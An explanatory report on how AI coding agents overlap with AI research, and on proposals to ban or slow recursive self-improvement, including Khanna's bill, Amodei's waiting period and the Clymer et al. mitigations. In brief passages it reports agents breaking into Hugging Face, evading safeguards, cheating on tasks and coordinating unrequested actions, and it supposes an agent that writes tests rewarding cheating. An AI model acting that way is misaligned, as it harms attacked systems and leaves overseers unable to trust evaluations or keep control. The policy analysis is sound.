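# Autonomy limits for AI coding agents as a way to ban AI self-improvement

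## Why coding agents and AI self-improvement are hard to separate

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and corrects software over many steps, using tools such as a command-line terminal. Ordinary businesses use coding agents to maintain websites, payroll systems and phone apps. The companies that develop the most capable AI models use the same agents to build their next models, and at least one of them, Anthropic, has warned that AI systems could eventually do that work with no people involved. One proposal for regulating AI would allow the everyday use but forbid the unsupervised building of new AI through an autonomy cap, a legal limit on how much of the work and how many of the decisions people may leave to the agent. The first difficulty is that building an AI model is mostly programming.

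### From instruction to tested code

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a harness, an ordinary program that runs the commands the model writes and returns the results to it. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* gives the example of a programmer who asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix a bug in an application's login code. The agent opens several files to find the relevant code, runs the project's existing tests to see which ones fail, edits the code and runs the tests again. A linter, a program that checks code for style and common mistakes, may then flag an error in the edit, so the agent corrects it and reruns the tests. Finally, the agent produces a commit, a labelled set of changes that is added to the project's history. The model chooses each action, while the harness executes it, collects the output, manages permissions and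 determines when the loop ends.

A programmer can supervise a coding agent through its permissions. The harness can be set to stop for approval before certain actions, such as deleting a file, installing a package from the internet or sending changes to the shared codebase. Fixing the login bug this way might require a handful of approvals, and the programmer sees most of the work as it happens. But the same programmer can also grant the permissions in advance, assign a larger task in the evening and go home. The loop may repeat hundreds of times overnight while nobody reads the commands, and in the morning there is a finished set of changes with a report of the tests. The model, harness and tools can be identical in both cases, with only the permission settings and the size of the task differing.

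With a human in the loop, the agent cannot take specified steps until a person approves them. With a human on the loop, the agent proceeds while a person watches and can stop it. With humans out of the loop, nobody watches the run, although someone may judge the result afterwards. In the overnight run, humans are out of the loop unless an engineer is on call and can halt it.

Long-running agents, which work for hours or days on one assignment without a person's input, became practical only recently. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, cites measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that would take a person about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 did so on tasks that would take a person 12 hours. Anthropic says agents can now also delegate hours of work to other agents,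 so a human supervisor may be watching one agent that directs several more.

### What building a model consists of

Developing a new AI model involves generating ideas, writing code, running experiments, training the model and evaluating it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides this work between two jobs. The report is based on a workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which projects get computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor it for crashes, fix bugs, make programs run faster, and collect or generate data. Apart from the experiments, the engineers' tasks are familiar ones at any software company, and much of the scientists' work leads to a request for code.

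An experiment at an AI laboratory is mostly a program. Someone changes a few lines of training code, runs it on a small model and compares the scores. Anthropic tests each new Claude model on a small version of this work. It gives Claude some code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. As Anthropic points out, the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the 52-fold result doesn't predict how much faster real training will become. The kind of task matters more here than the score, because a bank with a slow program and a good set of tests might assign the same task.

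People are needed during a full training run mainly to keep it going. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little explanation. Claude tested environment settings one at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crash, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says the work would normally take two to three days. Any company with a large data centre has incidents like this.

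Evaluation overlaps less with commercial work, but it is still software work. Toner and colleagues describe how developers now use language models at massive scale to grade other models' answers and filter training data, which previously took human judgement. One workshop participant, an employee of a leading AI company, was using internal tools to generate around a thousand practice environments (simulated tasks for training future models), far more than he could have made himself.

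The exception is choosing what to try, which is still largely human work and is the part of AI development that least resembles programming. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real research sessions at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the human had the better suggestion. Mythos Preview won 64% of these comparisons in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. This sample favours the models because it includes only moments when the researcher chose badly. On a separate set of 127 moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

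Because much of AI research closely resembles ordinary software engineering, AI companies have little need for a special tool to do it. Anthropic sells Claude Code, the agent that its own engineers use. OpenAI's engineering teams give Codex repetitive jobs such as renaming things and writing tests. Some employees of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, may also use Claude Code, a competitor's product, according to a Business Insider report cited in The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

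Suppose a bank's programmer asks an agent why a nightly program that recalculates interest keeps dropping the last records of each file, and an engineer at an AI laboratory asks the same about a program that feeds text to a model in training. The agent would open similar files, run similar tests and quite possibly make the same edit in both cases. Neither the requests nor the commands need to contain the words "artificial intelligence". OpenAI's command-line version of Codex even runs on the programmer's own machine, as Bolin explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026).

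### Research automation and recursive self-improvement

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce new AI systems. Toner and colleagues define it broadly, counting any use of AI that accelerates this work, up to "full automation", in which AI systems drive the entire process. By that definition, every laboratory mentioned so far already practises it. Much of it is internal deployment, a developer's use of its own models inside the company, often before public release.

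In recursive self-improvement, an AI system builds a more capable successor, which builds the next, with little or no human work. Anthropic defines it as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Each version of Claude could then build the next "without human involvement", a phrase of Anthropic's quoted in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Recursive self-improvement goes beyond research automation by removing the people and repeating the cycle. A laboratory where Claude writes all the code and runs all the experiments, while researchers choose the questions and judge the answers, has automated most of its research but has not reached recursive self-improvement.

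Companies disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an explainer by the Associated Press, reports that some apply the term to any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, while others reserve it for AI that works towards that goal fully autonomously. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the AP that a kind of recursive self-improvement has gone on for years, because people use one generation of models to write code for the next. A ban based on the loose definition would therefore outlaw the daily practice of the leading laboratories. A legislator who wants to leave commercial software alone needs the strict definition, which describes something that Anthropic, for one, says it has not reached. The law would also need a test of when human involvement has fallen low enough to count.

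Toner and colleagues give two reasons to worry about the strict version. As AI systems take over more of the research, people understand and control less of it. And if progress speeds up, researchers, executives and governments have less time to notice a dangerous capability and respond. Anthropic appears to share the concern. In a November 2026 amendment to its share prospectus, it wrote that it does not foresee being able to safely let Claude build successive generations of its most advanced models without meaningful human oversight or understanding, even if that becomes technically possible. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports the passage, along with Anthropic's estimate that it could "imminently" meet its own policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

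It is an open question whether automating research would lead to recursive self-improvement. Some participants at the Georgetown workshop expected compounding gains, with AI adding perhaps 20% to productivity at first, then multiplying it by ten, a hundred and a thousand as human involvement drops towards zero. Others appealed to Amdahl's law, a principle from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. On this view, even if AI wrote every line of code, progress would still be limited by how quickly people could think up new research programmes or operate data centres. An intermediate view was that research would move very fast but keep requiring new kinds of human contribution. Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence will settle the matter in advance, because people who expect fast progress can treat a bottleneck as a temporary fault in the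 tools, and sceptics can treat rapid automation as the easy part.

### How much of the code AI writes

Companies most readily publish the share of their code that AI produces. At Google, that share rose from 25% of new code in 2024 to 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% by April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Jon Keegan of Sherwood News quotes the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that all of this code is "approved by engineers" and that the engineers now direct "fully autonomous digital task forces". These statements can both be true, because engineers can approve finished code that agents wrote on their own.

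Anthropic's share rose faster. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into the company's shared codebase before a preview of Claude Code was released in February 2025, and over 80% by May 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September, citing Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October.

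The May figure covers only lines that went into production and that Anthropic could trace to Claude. The company's leaders were already estimating 90% or more at the time because they included scripts and experimental code, so the last two numbers don't show ten points of growth in four months. Infobae notes that Anthropic does not define "contribution" in the prospectus or say how much of the code reaches production without human editing.

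All of these figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that no third party has independently verified several of its operating metrics. The companies also have products to sell, and the trade outlet AI News Today, cited by Infobae, observed that the 90% figure doubles as advertising for Claude Code. Toner and colleagues report that private conversations with people in the industry confirm heavy real use, but an outsider cannot check whether the true share is 70% or 95%.

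Lines of code are a poor measure of research progress. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Anthropic calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that the company gave a multiple of more than 45 for the third quarter. If the two multiples counted the same thing, output per engineer would have grown more than fivefold in one quarter, which is hard to believe for anything other than the amount of code. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median estimate was that they produced around four times as much as they would without AI, and the company thought the real gain was somewhat lower.

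You also can't tell from a count of lines who decided what code to write. Claude could write all of Anthropic's code under close human direction without coming near recursive self-improvement, whereas writing half of it with no direction would come near. Anthropic publishes a separate index of how much of its model research and development Claude "leads", most recently 26%, all of it still under human supervision. An autonomy cap would have to regulate how much direction people give, because a bank and an AI lab may use coding agents in otherwise identical ways, even to make the same edits. Could a rule based only on the amount of human supervision allow coding agents in commercial software while forbidding recursive self-improvement?

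## The case for banning unsupervised self-improvement and permitting supervised agents

Supporters of a narrow ban think an autonomy limit could work if it also took account of what the agent is building. They would forbid AI systems only from improving AI systems without a person directing the work. A bank could still leave an agent to rewrite its payroll program overnight, because a payroll program isn't an AI system. An AI laboratory could still have agents write all of its training code, as long as researchers chose the experiments and judged the results.

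They argue first that faults could go unnoticed if an agent did every part of the job. An agent that built a new model by itself would prepare the training data, write the tests and grade the answers. If it had learned to pass tests by cheating, it might write tests that reward cheating, and the new model would score well on them. A researcher who read some of the answers might notice, because her judgement doesn't come from the same system. Without her, the new model could pass the fault on to its successor, and each generation would be more capable and harder to examine. Toner and colleagues' worry that people will understand and control less of the research is most serious in this case.

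A system that improves itself could also outpace the people overseeing it, including outside evaluators and regulators. The Mail & Guardian opinion article *Should humans control autonomous AI?* (2026) contrasts recursive self-improvement with "human-led retraining". Companies already retrain their models all the time, but each round has to wait for people to decide what to change, and evaluators and regulators can use that wait to do their own work.

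The argument also depends on the claim that a ban would do companies little commercial harm. Businesses pay for coding agents to fix bugs, write tests and maintain applications, and none of this requires an agent to design its own replacement. BOL News reports that OpenAI, like Anthropic, says fully autonomous recursive self-improvement has not happened yet. By the companies' own account, then, a legislature could forbid it now without closing a product line or stopping a project. That is a reason to act early, since a ban will meet more resistance once companies earn money from what it forbids.

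This claim is more likely to hold for current sales than for future ones. Claude Code customers don't need AI that improves itself, but they would presumably pay for the better model that resulted. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accuses Anthropic of boasting to prospective investors that recursive self-improvement is its "competitive advantage". Tegmark is hostile to Anthropic, but if he is right about the pitch, the company expects to make a good deal of money from the activity that a ban would eventually forbid.

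### From the Beijing statement to calls for a ban

The idea of banning unsupervised self-improvement predates the agents it would now apply to. In March 2024, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, signed a statement in Beijing that named five red lines for AI development. One was that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This included creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so an AI could cross the line without changing itself. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. Coding agents could then manage only a few minutes' work, so the red line was a precaution against something no system could do.

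The Beijing signatories asked for both human approval and assistance, which is stricter than requiring approval alone. A manager who signs off a plan on Monday and returns on Friday to a finished model has approved the work but not assisted with it. The signatories did not say how much assistance would be enough, so even restarting a crashed training job could arguably count.

The Pro-Human AI Declaration, which the Future of Life Institute lists among its recent projects, similarly calls for a ban on AI systems designed to copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist being shut down. This clause has no equivalent of "approval and assistance", so only the word "autonomously" separates permitted from forbidden improvement.

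By September 2026 the danger looked less remote. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. On 11 September Bengio published a post about agents that had allegedly tried to evade safeguards, cheated on their tasks and coordinated actions that nobody had told them to take. BOL News reports that he has called for a ban on fully autonomous recursive self-improvement. It paraphrases him as saying that AI systems should not independently develop more capable successors "if doing so could push them beyond meaningful human oversight". A company could try to avoid such a ban by showing that its own process would stay within oversight. But the wording is the outlet's, so it is weak evidence that Bengio intended to allow that exception.

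Bengio's other public remarks suggest why he singled out self-improvement. He has argued that it is absurd to race to have today's untrustworthy models design their successors. In an interview with the news agency AFP on 15 September, published in The Straits Times as *'Godfather of AI' says humanity is 'losing control' of the technology*, he compared AI with nuclear weapons and asked for "institutions, treaties, and democratic safeguards". He also runs LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build a new kind of advanced AI that is trustworthy by design. The Canadian and German governments gave it 300 million Canadian dollars the day after the interview. So he objects to handing AI development to systems that nobody can yet trust, not to building more advanced AI, and his objection would weaken if someone built a system that people could trust.

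The Future of Life Institute took a firmer position over the autumn. On 28 September its policy director responded to a joint call by heads of state for control of the most advanced models. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, Brakel (2026) endorsed a request from Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, that countries press companies to limit self-improvement until researchers have done the work to make it safe. Brakel also wanted binding oversight of AI and public money for hardware verification, technology that could help China and the United States check each other's compliance with a future agreement. On self-improvement, he asked for pressure on companies and a limit, which is some way short of a ban.

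On 18 November, shortly before Anthropic's stock-market flotation, the Future of Life Institute publicised a statement against the company. The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, said that Anthropic should "immediately stop the drive for RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and push for binding legislation that makes its competitors stop too. He said, without citing a survey, that "most experts" believe people will lose control if AI systems are allowed to "autonomously improve themselves or build their own successors".

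In the same publication, the institute cites Claude's 90% share of Anthropic's code as evidence that "the recursive loop is in full swing". By Aguirre's wording, the loop isn't in full swing, or at least the figure isn't evidence that it is, because Anthropic's researchers still direct the work. The mistake is serious for anyone who wants a narrow ban, because a law that treated the share of AI-written code as proof of self-improvement would also forbid supervised coding agents inside the laboratories.

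### Khanna's bill

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, wants to write a ban into American law. He gave a summary of his Human Control Over AI Act to CNBC, which reported on it on 28 September. Stan (2026) relays that report in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* and describes a bill that Khanna planned to introduce. It isn't clear whether he has since introduced it, and a summary doesn't give the bill's exact wording. Semafor reported that an earlier five-step plan, which Khanna posted on X, included certification of new models, criminal penalties and a new federal agency.

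The bill would ban models that recursively self-improve or that change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls on their own. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) calls the ban temporary, but it has no end date in Stan's account. It would last until federal guardrails exist and an agency approves the activity, so a company would need permission even after the government had written its rules. It is unclear whether the agency would approve one project at a time or lift the ban for everyone.

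The bill would create that agency to oversee models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The agency would write safety rules, set standards for human control, and license the training and deployment of models. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory (those building the most capable models) and report directly to the agency. Khanna told CNBC that he based the bill on talks with AI safety nonprofits, including METR, and not on what AI executives asked for.

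Employees who switch off a model's safeguards, logs, containment or kill switch would face criminal penalties, as would anyone who knowingly deploys a system without authorisation. Under the bill, deploying a model that destroyed civilian populations would be a crime against humanity. Companies would also need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. Stan specifies no prison terms or fines, and no separate penalty for running a self-improvement process inside a laboratory. A prosecutor might be able to charge an employee who ran one with unauthorised deployment, but only if the final text counted a company's own use of a model as deployment.

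Commercial coding agents fall outside the ban, but the ban is one narrow clause in a broader bill that would still regulate them. Codex and Claude Code run on models from two of the four companies that Khanna names, and those companies would need a federal licence to train and deploy those models. A bank that only wants its bugs fixed could use an agent with or without supervision, provided the agency had licensed the underlying model.

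In October, while running for the US Senate in Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed proposed banning recursive self-improvement and creating a Cabinet-level agency that could inspect laboratories, block releases and order shutdowns, Common Dreams reported. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause work on systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would rather limit the speed of self-improvement than ban it, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

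### What the proposals mean by "autonomous"

None of the proposals, as published or reported, expressly permits coding agents. They do not restrict ordinary commercial use because they do not mention it, and they differ in how much supervised AI development they would allow.

| Proposal | Wording on autonomy | Consequence for supervised AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement | "without explicit human approval and assistance" | Allowed if a person approves it and helps |
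| Pro-Human AI Declaration | Bars systems designed to improve themselves autonomously | Allowed by implication |
| Bengio, in BOL News | "fully autonomous" | Allowed by implication, even with little supervision |
| Brakel | None; asks for a limit on "the use of recursive self improvement" | Depends on the definition of self-improvement |
| Aguirre, for the Future of Life Institute | "autonomously improve themselves or build their own successors" | Allowed by implication |
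| Khanna, in Stan | "on their own", but only for changes to a model's objectives and controls | Depends on the definition of self-improvement |
| El-Sayed, in Common Dreams | None | Depends on the definition of self-improvement |

If a proposal doesn't mention autonomy, its scope depends on the meaning of "recursive self-improvement". If the term has the loose meaning that John Thickstun gives it, El-Sayed's ban would stop work that people direct every day, and so might the first part of Khanna's. Brakel's phrase "the use of" implies that companies are already doing it. If all three meant the strict definition, adding a few words to their proposals would make that clear.

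Bengio's word "fully" creates the opposite risk, that a ban would cover too little. In an Associated Press article in Fortune, a physics professor also objected to "full autonomy", calling it "the worst idea in the history of humanity". Hardly any process counts as fully autonomous if the term excludes every process that one person can stop or has to sign off at the end. A laboratory could remove nearly everyone from its research, keep a single reviewer and say truthfully that a human was involved.

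The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act suggests human review as another possible test. As described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the bill would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to track how AI systems "autonomously research and develop" later models, but it would not forbid anything. Federal evaluators could also ask companies to estimate how much work their systems complete "without human review". Human review is easier to document than human direction, but it can happen after the system has acted.

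An agent could spend a month developing a new model while a researcher only approves the plan at the start and reads the results at the end. The Beijing signatories would probably object, because nobody assisted. Under Bengio's wording the project might be legal, since a person both began and judged it. Aguirre would presumably call it autonomous. If the researcher's reading counted as review, the company might leave the whole month out of its estimate under the monitoring bill. These people all want to keep humans involved in AI development, yet they would disagree about this fairly simple case.

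The Beijing statement and the Pro-Human AI Declaration raise a different problem for commercial agents, because both concern what a system can do or what its makers designed it to do. A coding agent good enough to build its own successor might breach such a rule while fixing a bank's website. Companies sell the same agents they use for research, so a ban on the ability could take a commercial product off the market. To spare ordinary software, a legislator would have to ban running an agent on AI development without supervision, and leave the agent legal.

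### The broader case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) go much further in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They object to full autonomy for any purpose, not only for work on AI. They were researchers at Hugging Face, whose platform OpenAI's agents broke into in 2026.

Mitchell and colleagues grade systems on five levels by how much the model controls what a program does. At the first level, the model's output, such as a summary for the program to display, has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model picks between paths that a programmer has written, such as sending a complaint to billing or to technical support. At the third, it chooses which tool to run and with what inputs, for example to look up an order in a database. A multi-step agent, at the fourth level, also decides whether to continue and what to do next. At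 the fifth level, which Mitchell and colleagues call fully autonomous, the model writes and runs new code, so it can go beyond the functions that people have given it.

Mitchell and colleagues weigh the benefits and risks of agents for values including safety, privacy, security and accuracy, and conclude that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. An assistant that drafts an email may get a fact wrong, but the user can correct it before sending. If the assistant can also search the user's files, send the email and act on the reply, it can spread the error or disclose something private before the user knows about it. Their paper also cites a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching and people averted disaster by checking other warning systems. The incident is a powerful argument against automating a nuclear response,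 but a weaker one against automating website maintenance, because someone can usually restore yesterday's version of the site.

Their case rests on reasoning about possible harms, with examples, and not on a count of how often agents at each level cause damage. The Hugging Face breach is better evidence than anything they had in 2025, but the agents involved were not building a successor, so a ban on unsupervised self-improvement would not have applied to them. If an ordinary agent can do grave damage without improving anything, a narrow ban leaves out much of the danger. An opinion article in Common Dreams, by contrast, argues that Anthropic's plan to have Mythos Preview build later models is more dangerous than the model's skill at hacking.

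The problem with the broader rule is that all coding agents write and run new code. Codex does this when it fixes a login bug, whether the programmer approves every command or leaves it unsupervised. Read literally, the five levels put nearly every commercial coding agent in the class that Mitchell and colleagues say nobody should develop.

Mitchell and colleagues reply that they do not oppose agents in general. They think semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control, have a better balance of benefit and risk. They ask for technical and legal means of preserving that control, and for ways to verify that an agent cannot override the limits people set. By this standard, a coding agent that writes and runs its own code would still count as semi-autonomous if it could change files in only one project and had to ask before publishing anything.

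The reply would allow most commercial agents, but it relies largely on permission settings, which a programmer can change in a minute. The five levels leave these settings out because they describe what the model decides within a program. A law that copied the levels would forbid the login fix, while a law based on the reply would have to specify how much control is enough. The bank's overnight run would then be a hard case, because the agent stays within limits that a person set but nobody is watching it.

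## The case for slowing self-improvement while keeping people involved

A law could avoid defining "autonomous" by controlling how soon a company may use each new model to build the next one. Dario Amodei's speed limit is a rule of this kind. He thinks AI companies should keep automating their research, but slowly enough for people to test each model before it helps build a better one, and under conditions that get stricter as models become more capable.

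Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), links to a July open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The second is that the attack on Hugging Face had shown that a swarm of agents could go after targets nobody had given it. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet.

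Amodei saw little point in the pause campaigners proposed in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn from them how a capable system might deceive or cheat. Researchers could now use a pause to study this in today's models. He believes "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. His later proposals can be judged by whether they would add anything close to that much time.

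The September essay called first for companies to admit outside evaluators, then for democratic countries to coordinate the pace of their own companies, and finally for an understanding with authoritarian governments. According to Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, the essay had already suggested a "speed limit" on self-improvement as a subject for the global talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the essay within a day.

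AI companies can't safely agree among themselves on how fast to go. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that American courts could treat such a deal as competitors agreeing to restrict output or slow innovation, which would raise problems under the Sherman Act, the main US competition law. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. A company can slow down alone, but companies that want to slow down together probably need the government's help.

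### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law built on five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The first would require companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model whenever they start training it or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Anthropic had long asked for assessments of models on sale. Internal deployment matters more for self-improvement, since a model can do months of AI research before any customer sees it.

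Under the second principle, government agencies or testers they license would examine frontier models. The government could block a public release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The third principle would give outside inspectors, called embedded evaluators, roughly an employee's access inside every frontier company. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supports all three principles on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does.

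The fourth principle is the speed limit. Amodei objects to treating recursive self-improvement (RSI) as all-or-nothing. His range runs from routine jobs, such as having a model write code that filters training data, to "full RSI", meaning RSI in the strict sense, which he thinks would be dangerous for any company to attempt. To draw a line between them, he suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which nobody could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen this period substantially.

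The fifth principle, as Common Dreams summarises it, would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further. This is the part of the outline where the conditions get stricter as models become more capable.

Anthropic has adopted a small version of the fourth principle on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make later models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the company may lengthen the wait. Anthropic has also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January.

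### How much time a wait would buy

Suppose a laboratory finishes a model on 1 January 2027 and has to wait 60 days before using it to help build a successor. The model may start helping on 2 March. Even if it built the successor instantly, the successor could not help build the next model until 1 May. At most six of these handovers fit in a year. A 90-day wait would allow four, and Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow 26.

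Building a model also takes time, so the real number would be lower. Anthropic's release dates give a rough idea of its pace. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a software engineer's blog, records that Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, 48 days later. If each model took 48 days to build with its predecessor's help, a laboratory with no waiting period could complete seven new generations in a year. A 14-day wait would reduce this to five, a 60-day wait to three and a 90-day wait to two.

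Release dates are a poor guide to training dates, though. Amodei has said that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, so even a 90-day wait would have ended before customers got the model. In such a case, the wait would slow only the company's own research and would not reduce its sales. Companies also develop several models at once, so the November model may not have been developed from the September one.

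The calculations so far also assume that research stops during the wait, but the laboratory would carry on with its previous model and might finish the next one before it could use the newest. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated this and found that the older model is usually only slightly behind, so the wait delays progress less than one might expect. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Like Lifland, they used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so the two sets of estimates are not independent.

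| Waiting period | Most handovers in a year | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | 4 to 6 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Lifland stresses that his figures are medians of wide ranges. He also assumes, generously, that the wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps.

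In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) did a simpler calculation, assuming that people would lose control after six more generations of Claude and that all progress would stop during each wait. Anthropic's 14-day wait would then gain 84 days in total. A 60-day wait would gain about a year and a 90-day wait about a year and a half, which is close to what Amodei hoped for in September. But progress would continue during the waits, and the simulated delay for a 60-day wait is about four months. If the simulation is even roughly right, the waiting period Amodei recommends would not gain as much time as his own argument calls for.

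Postponing the training run delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities even less, by only two or three days in Lifland's model, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. But a delay can be useful without slowing capabilities much. Amodei says that this one let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and that they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

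### What a wait does not limit

A waiting period doesn't limit autonomy. After the 60 or 90 days, a laboratory could have the model design its successor with nobody directing the work, and the rule wouldn't apply again until the successor was finished. Amodei wrote on X, when announcing the essay, that the speed limit would "make sure humans stay in the loop of AI development". A wait gives people time to examine a model, but it doesn't require anyone to approve the model's later work. Any such requirement would have to come from the other four principles.

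During the wait, the rule would be stricter than an autonomy cap. An engineer could not ask the new model to repair a bug in the training code, even if she approved every command. Once the wait ended, the same model could run the whole training project overnight. The rule also would not limit how many copies of the model a company ran or how much computing power it gave them, so the company could make up some of the lost time by running more agents afterwards.

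Commercial software would be almost entirely unaffected, which is the main attraction for anyone who doesn't want to restrict ordinary coding agents. A bank could use the new model from the day of its release, with as little supervision as it liked. Under Anthropic's voluntary version, if the company released a model within the 14 days, engineers at a rival that uses Claude Code could in principle apply it to their own AI research before Anthropic's staff could. Amodei's proposed law would close this gap because it restricts what the model is used for, whoever is using it.

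The law would then have to distinguish capability research from other work. Anthropic exempts alignment, security and safety work from its wait, and Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which projects qualify. Plenty of work would count as both exempt work and capability research. For example, a researcher might use the new model to speed up software that tests other models for dangerous behaviour, and a colleague might use the same software to find which training method gives the highest scores.

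### Conditions on the work itself

Other proposals set conditions on automated research without restricting when it happens. The best developed of these, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), predates Amodei's essays. Clymer, Duan and colleagues start from the Beijing statement's requirement of human approval and assistance, but concede that the criteria for meaningful human approval are unclear. They therefore recommend four safeguards for any developer whose agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development, whether or not a person formally approves each step.

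The first is that developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even after agents take over the work. If an agent rewrites the tests for a new model, someone at the company should know what the tests now measure and why a pass means that the model is safe. This comes closest to requiring human involvement. An engineer who approved the new tests without reading them would not meet this standard.

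As a second safeguard, developers should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse the company's computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run. Third, developers should promptly tell their home government when AI-accelerated research produces a capability that could be catastrophic. Fourth, their security should be strong enough to stop insiders and outsiders from stealing critical AI software, because a thief who took software capable of rapid self-improvement could continue improving it elsewhere.

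A company could adopt all four immediately without slowing down or interfering with a commercial coding agent. But the first is hard to turn into law, because it is much harder for an inspector to establish that anyone thoroughly understood a test than to check whether a person approved it. Clymer, Duan and colleagues avoid the question of what counts as approval, but a regulator who followed them would have to decide what counts as understanding.

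OpenAI proposed in September that companies should produce safety cases before they continue training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. Engineers write them for nuclear plants and aircraft. This proposal and Amodei's fifth principle would both let research continue as fast as the evidence for its safety allows, so a company with a convincing argument might hardly have to slow down.

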